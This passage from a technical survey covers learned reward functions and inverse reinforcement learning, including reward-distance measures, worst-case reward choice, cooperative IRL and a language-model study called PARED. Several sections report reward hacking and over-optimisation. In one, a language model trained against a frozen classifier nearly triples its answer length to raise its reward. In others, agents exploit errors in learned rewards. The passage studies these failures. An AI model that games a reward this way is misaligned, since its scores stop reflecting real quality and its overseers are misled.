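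Optimisation makes such errors more harmful, because the agent searches for high values of the learned reward, including values that are high by mistake. Suppose 100 places that no demonstration entered are all worth 0, but the learned value of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the bedroom is worth 2, a robot that has explored all 100 places will find at least one that looks better than the bedroom 90 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a robot that has explored only three. A more thorough search can therefore produce worse behaviour from the same reward.

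Errors of this kind occur even when the training data include the true rewards. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained networks to predict known rewards from images of an expert's behaviour in gridworlds and Atari games. One network closely matched the true reward in its training environment but had learned a different rule. Adding a second goal distorted its output, although the resulting policy was still good. Adding an object that destroyed the goal was worse, because the learned reward encouraged the agent to go to that object and so receive no true reward.

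### Training a new policy on a finished reward

In adversarial IRL, the policy and the reward are learned together, so a good policy doesn't prove that the reward is good. A stricter test is to freeze the reward and train a new policy on it from random weights. Gleave and colleagues did this in the maze that Fu and colleagues had used. The table shows average returns under the true reward (higher is better).

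| Source of the reward | Policy trained alongside it | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Predicting known rewards | | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons of trajectories | | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policies that adversarial IRL trained alongside its rewards were nearly as good as one trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the learned rewards failed even in the original maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards were reasonable in the states the first policy visited but not in those an untrained policy visits.

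This conflicts with the results of Fu and colleagues, who trained successful new policies with state-only rewards, and of Yu and colleagues, who did the same with PEMIRL. Success may depend on details of training that none of these experiments isolated. The rewards learned from labels and comparisons also had an advantage, because a program with access to the true reward generated their training data.

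*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied such failures in rewards learned from comparisons. Each reward was learned while an agent trained on it. A program compared pairs of short recordings of the agent and usually chose the one with the higher true return.

McKinney and colleagues gave this agent between one million and eight million steps of practice on the simulated half-cheetah, always with 2,000 comparisons. More practice improved the agent but worsened new policies trained on the finished reward. They think this happened because a well-practised agent produces mostly good recordings, so the reward network learns little about how to get from bad behaviour to good. They did not find the same effect in a small grid. If they are right about the half-cheetah, demonstrations are an even riskier source, because an expert's recordings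 contain almost nothing but good behaviour.

The second environment had two rooms, and the true reward favoured staying in the inner one. The practising agent rarely visited the outer room, and single reward networks sometimes wrongly gave places there very high values. Some new policies did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Averaging five reward networks removed these failures in all 20 runs.

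In the example with 100 unexplored places, averaging five networks with independent errors reduces the standard deviation to 0.45, and the chance that any of the 100 places looks better than the bedroom falls below one in a thousand. But networks trained on the same demonstrations may share some errors, which averaging doesn't remove.

The length of training also affects how well a proxy reward works. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that corrects a proxy reward using human feedback. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when the new policy trained for many more steps than the correction process had used.

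### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Retraining is expensive, and a failure may be the fault of the training algorithm instead of the reward. Gleave and colleagues therefore compare rewards directly with a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first puts each reward R into a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

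where the capital letters inside the brackets are states and actions drawn at random. If someone adds a potential to the reward, the extra terms cancel. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

EPIC thus ignores potential shaping, added constants and positive scaling, which are harmless in any house with the same discount factor.

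EPIC doesn't ignore S′-redistribution, which is also harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of measures that do, including the one that Skalse and Abate used to study misspecification. One version replaces each reward with

E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V is the value function of a fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random, and the average is over the next states that the action can lead to. It then scales both results to the same length and measures the distance between them.

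The three routes illustrate how the measures differ. Suppose the person's reward is 2 for the corridor, 1 for the rug and 0 for the stairs, while the robot has learned 2, 0 and 1. The task ends after one choice. Halving STARC puts both measures on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Corridor open | Corridor closed |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, covering all three routes equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| EPIC, covering only the corridor and the rug | 0 | 0 |
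| STARC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Robot's loss | 0 | 1 |

EPIC has the same value for both houses because it doesn't use the transition probabilities. This is convenient when nobody knows where the robot will work, but EPIC can miss an error in any state that the coverage distribution leaves out. STARC detects the complete reversal after the corridor closes only if the observer calculates it for the new house.

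Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the loss from optimising the wrong reward, even in an unseen environment, if the coverage distribution includes the transitions that the optimal policies produce there. The bound is loose. With a discount factor of 0.9, ideal coverage and rewards of typical size 1, the bound is 160 times the distance. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the loss cannot exceed 20 anyway, so the bound is uninformative for distances above 0.125.

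Skalse and colleagues object that this bound measures loss on a scale that grows with the size of the rewards, which can be large even when the agent's choices make little difference. They instead measure loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. They prove upper and lower bounds on the worst such loss that are proportional to the STARC distance, and show that EPIC provides no upper bound of this kind.

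Both measures predicted policy quality in experiments. In the maze, with coverage from a mixture of random and expert behaviour, the EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.06 or less for the two rewards that trained good policies, and 0.40 and 0.89 for the two adversarial rewards. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with loss was 0.856 for a STARC measure, 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, a measure from *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that takes the transitions into account.

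EPIC can fail badly when coverage comes only from an expert. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward that matched the true one everywhere except near a place behind the wall, where it was higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was below 0.001 when measured on expert behaviour, yet a policy trained on it scored −30.4. The distance rose to 0.40 with the mixed coverage. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* raises the opposite concern that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike their training data, where their values are inaccurate. This objection is fair for impossible transitions, but a new policy may well make some of the other unfamiliar transitions.

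STARC distances are hard to estimate in large environments. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0, and 1.71 between two opposite ones, whose true distance is 2. The estimates ranked the test rewards in the expected order, but they were too inaccurate for calculating a safe limit on the loss.

Both measures also need a trustworthy reward to compare against, which exists in a benchmark but not for the person with the cup. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods, because rewards that agree are more likely to be correct. However, methods that share a wrong assumption about the expert could still learn the same wrong reward.

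### Treating a reward as evidence

The robot can also be more cautious in how it interprets its learned reward. Suppose the new house has a woven mat and the person's house had none. A method that penalises large weights gives "mat" a weight of zero, because the demonstrations contain no evidence about mats. A robot that takes this zero literally will treat mats as harmless.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) address this problem in *Inverse Reward Design*, for rewards that a programmer has written. They assume that the programmer chose the reward because it produces good behaviour in the environments she had in mind. The probability that she writes a particular reward is proportional to

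exp(β × true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment),

where β measures how carefully she chooses. The robot combines this with a prior to get a distribution over the true reward.

If the training house has no mats, the robot's behaviour there never involves one, so the true weight for mats has no effect on this probability. Reading the reward therefore does not change the robot's belief about mats. If the training house has a rug and the programmer writes a penalty of 1 for it, the robot learns that this penalty produces good behaviour there, but a penalty of 5 might produce the same behaviour and be closer to the true one.

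A reward learned from two demonstrated trips has been shown to work only in the house where the person made them. The robot therefore needs a prior for everything that was absent from that house, and a rule for how to act when it is still uncertain about the reward.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Suppose earlier tasks suggest a 0.2 probability that crossing a mat reduces this person's reward by 10, and a 0.8 probability that it has no effect. A detour reduces her reward by 3. The loss is how much worse the robot does than if it had known her reward function.

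| Robot's choice | Loss if the mat doesn't matter | Loss if crossing costs 10 | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the mat | 0 | 7 | 1.4 | 7 |
| Take the detour | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 3 |

A robot that minimises its average loss crosses the mat, but would switch to the detour if the probability that the mat matters exceeded 0.3. One that minimises its worst loss takes the detour whatever the probability. If the robot may choose at random, crossing on 30 per cent of trips lowers its worst average loss to 2.1, and the average is the same under either reward.

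*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) develops the worst-case rule for any use of a learned reward. The robot picks the option whose largest loss across all rewards in the compatible set is smallest. It can also use this loss to judge whether its data are good enough. If the loss is too high, the robot needs more information or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

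They illustrate this with a road where a person, Alice, attaches unknown values to a ball, a square and a triangle, and they estimate how much more she would value always steering right than always steering left. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the compatible rewards put the difference anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02, so these six pieces of information were not enough to establish even which policy she preferred. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an estimate from an arbitrary compatible reward could be wrong by 1.64. The true difference was 0.39. Their algorithm only compares two given policies, and finding the best policy under the worst-case rule is generally much harder.

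The worst-case rule also depends on how large the rewards can be. If there is any chance, however small, that a mat carries a penalty of 1,000, the robot would accept any detour with a total penalty below 500. With no limit on the rewards, the worst loss can be infinite whatever the robot does.

### Choosing a central reward

In their work on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli prefer averaging over compatible rewards. In their view, picking any compatible reward is too optimistic, and the worst-case rule can be too cautious. Ramachandran and Amir had shown that minimising the average loss means acting optimally for the mean reward, so the remaining choice is which prior to use to compute that mean.

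A common choice treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can make some policies more probable than others before anyone has seen the expert. They construct priors that make every policy equally probable in the expert's environment, and the mean of the compatible rewards then has a simple formula. Apart from scaling and added constants, it is:

| Model of the expert | Mean reward for action a in state s |
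|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 if she takes a in s, 0 if she takes another action |
| Soft-optimal | log π(a\|s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | log π(a\|s) minus the log-probability of her most likely action in s |

The robot can estimate these rewards from recordings, without a model of the house. For an optimal expert who visits 20 states, each on at least a tenth of her trips, about 60 trips are enough to learn the first reward exactly with 95 per cent confidence. The bound for a soft-optimal expert is far higher, at about 1.4 million trips if there are 100 states and four actions, she visits every state on at least a tenth of her trips, no action has a probability below 5 per cent, and the allowed error is 0.5.

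However, the first formula is the reward that fits any behaviour without explaining it. The second is the reward that basic adversarial IRL learns, and it sent the agent into the blocked route when Fu and colleagues moved the wall. Lazzati and Metelli's own simulations suggest a similar problem. In a 10 × 10 grid where the arrow actions had been reversed, the policies largely repeated the expert's actions, although these now led the opposite way. A robot with such a reward is rewarded only for doing what the person did in the same place, not for delivering the cup.

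This follows from treating all policies as equally likely. An observer who knows that people usually carry cups to some destination should use that knowledge in the prior.

### When the robot can keep asking

The choice between these rules matters less if the robot can ask the person about the mat. Suppose she answers truthfully, and interrupting her counts as a loss of 2 whichever reward is correct. A robot using the worst-case rule would ask, since 2 is less than the worst-case losses of its other options, 3 and 2.1. With the average rule it would still cross, for an average loss of 1.4, and would ask only if the loss from asking were smaller than that.

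*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) models the interaction between a person and a robot as a game. Both try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows it. The robot can ask, watch, or try something that is easy to undo, and it values information by how much it could improve its actions.

The person's best behaviour changes too, because in this game she benefits when the robot learns, whereas an expert in ordinary IRL acts as if nobody were watching. She might walk through a room she would normally avoid to show the robot how she treats mats. A robot that took this for an ordinary trip would wrongly infer that she likes the room. The robot therefore has to know that she is teaching, and she needs some idea of how it will interpret her actions.

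Asking more questions can't make up for a missing feature or a prior that rules out the true reward. The game is also hard to solve for all but small problems, because each player's best action depends on what the robot might come to believe.

### Rewards for language models

Researchers can also test proxy rewards outside robotics, on language models. Developers often train these models on expert answers by supervised fine-tuning, a form of behavioural cloning that makes each token (a word or part of one) in those answers more probable. Preference comparisons are a common source of rewards, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that they are noisy and costly to collect, and that demonstrations can contain richer information.

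The two approaches overlap. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning implicitly learns a reward for every token. This is possible because, if we set all state values to zero in Cao and colleagues' formula, the log-probability of each token is a reward that explains the expert's text. This reward is also the centroid for a soft-optimal expert and has the same weakness outside familiar situations. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) instead uses an adversarial method to infer an explicit reward for reasoning steps from experts' written reasoning.

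Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, compare an explicit reward with fine-tuning in detail. The task is to answer users' questions in a way that suits either an adult or a child. Their method, PARED, works as follows:

1. Collect expert answers, and sample answers from the model being trained.
2. Describe each answer by eight features, which are its helpfulness, its harmlessness, its length and the shares of five topics. Another language model scores the first two.
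3. For each audience, train a simple classifier to tell the expert's answers from the model's.
4. Train the model to increase the classifier's log-probability that an expert wrote the answer, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.
5. Update the classifier regularly on the model's latest answers.

The trained model was Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model with about three billion parameters. A larger model wrote all the demonstrations, and a third judged the results. The table shows the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, in which the judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

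| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0 | 57.9 |
| PARED from the original model | 72.1 | 64.6 |
| PARED after fine-tuning | 85.8 | 65.5 |
| Direct preference optimisation after fine-tuning | 82.0 | |
| Maximising helpfulness and harmlessness scores after fine-tuning | 73.8 | |

With 4,000 demonstrations, using the learned reward after fine-tuning improved on fine-tuning alone, but the learned reward could not replace fine-tuning. With 500, the learned reward did somewhat better than fine-tuning from either starting point. Maximising the two scores directly made the fine-tuned model worse, so it was useful to learn what combination of features the expert's answers had.

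The pattern varied with the model and the questions. For Gemma 3-4B, another small model, maximising the scores directly reached 75.9 per cent, compared with 61.8 for PARED after fine-tuning and 50.1 for fine-tuning alone. On a second set of questions, PARED reached 71.7 per cent from the original Qwen model and 66.6 after fine-tuning, while fine-tuning alone reached 56.1.

Wiliński and colleagues also produced a clear case of over-optimisation by skipping step 5. The first classifier had learned that longer answers were more likely to be the expert's. When they kept that classifier frozen, the fine-tuned model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. For the child audience, this increase in length alone raises the classifier's odds that an expert wrote the answer about eightfold, ignoring interactions with other features.

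By the end, the classifier scored a randomly chosen expert answer above a randomly chosen model answer only 7.6 per cent of the time. The judge preferred the model's answers to the original's 58.1 per cent of the time, compared with 85.8 per cent when the classifier kept learning. With these updates, the average answer length stayed near 648 tokens.

Removing length from the features worked almost as well. The fine-tuned model then reached 83.7 per cent with a frozen classifier and 84.6 with an updated one. Training from the original model also reached 84.6, up from 72.1 with length included, and beat fine-tuning alone. So the choice of features mattered at least as much as the updates. A developer could find the problem by reading the classifier's weights, but this would be much harder with a neural network that has millions of them.

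Updating the classifier also has a drawback. As the model's answers come to resemble the expert's, the classifier has less to distinguish, and its reward becomes less informative. The final reward may therefore be poor for training another model, as in the maze. The judge's verdicts are also uncertain evidence, because Wiliński and colleagues used a single language model as judge, and it may favour certain styles or lengths.

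Even the smaller set in these experiments has 250 answers for each audience, far more than the two trips with a cup. The model could already answer questions before training, and a model with 27 billion parameters supplied the scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The demonstrations only had to show how to weigh eight features that someone had already chosen.
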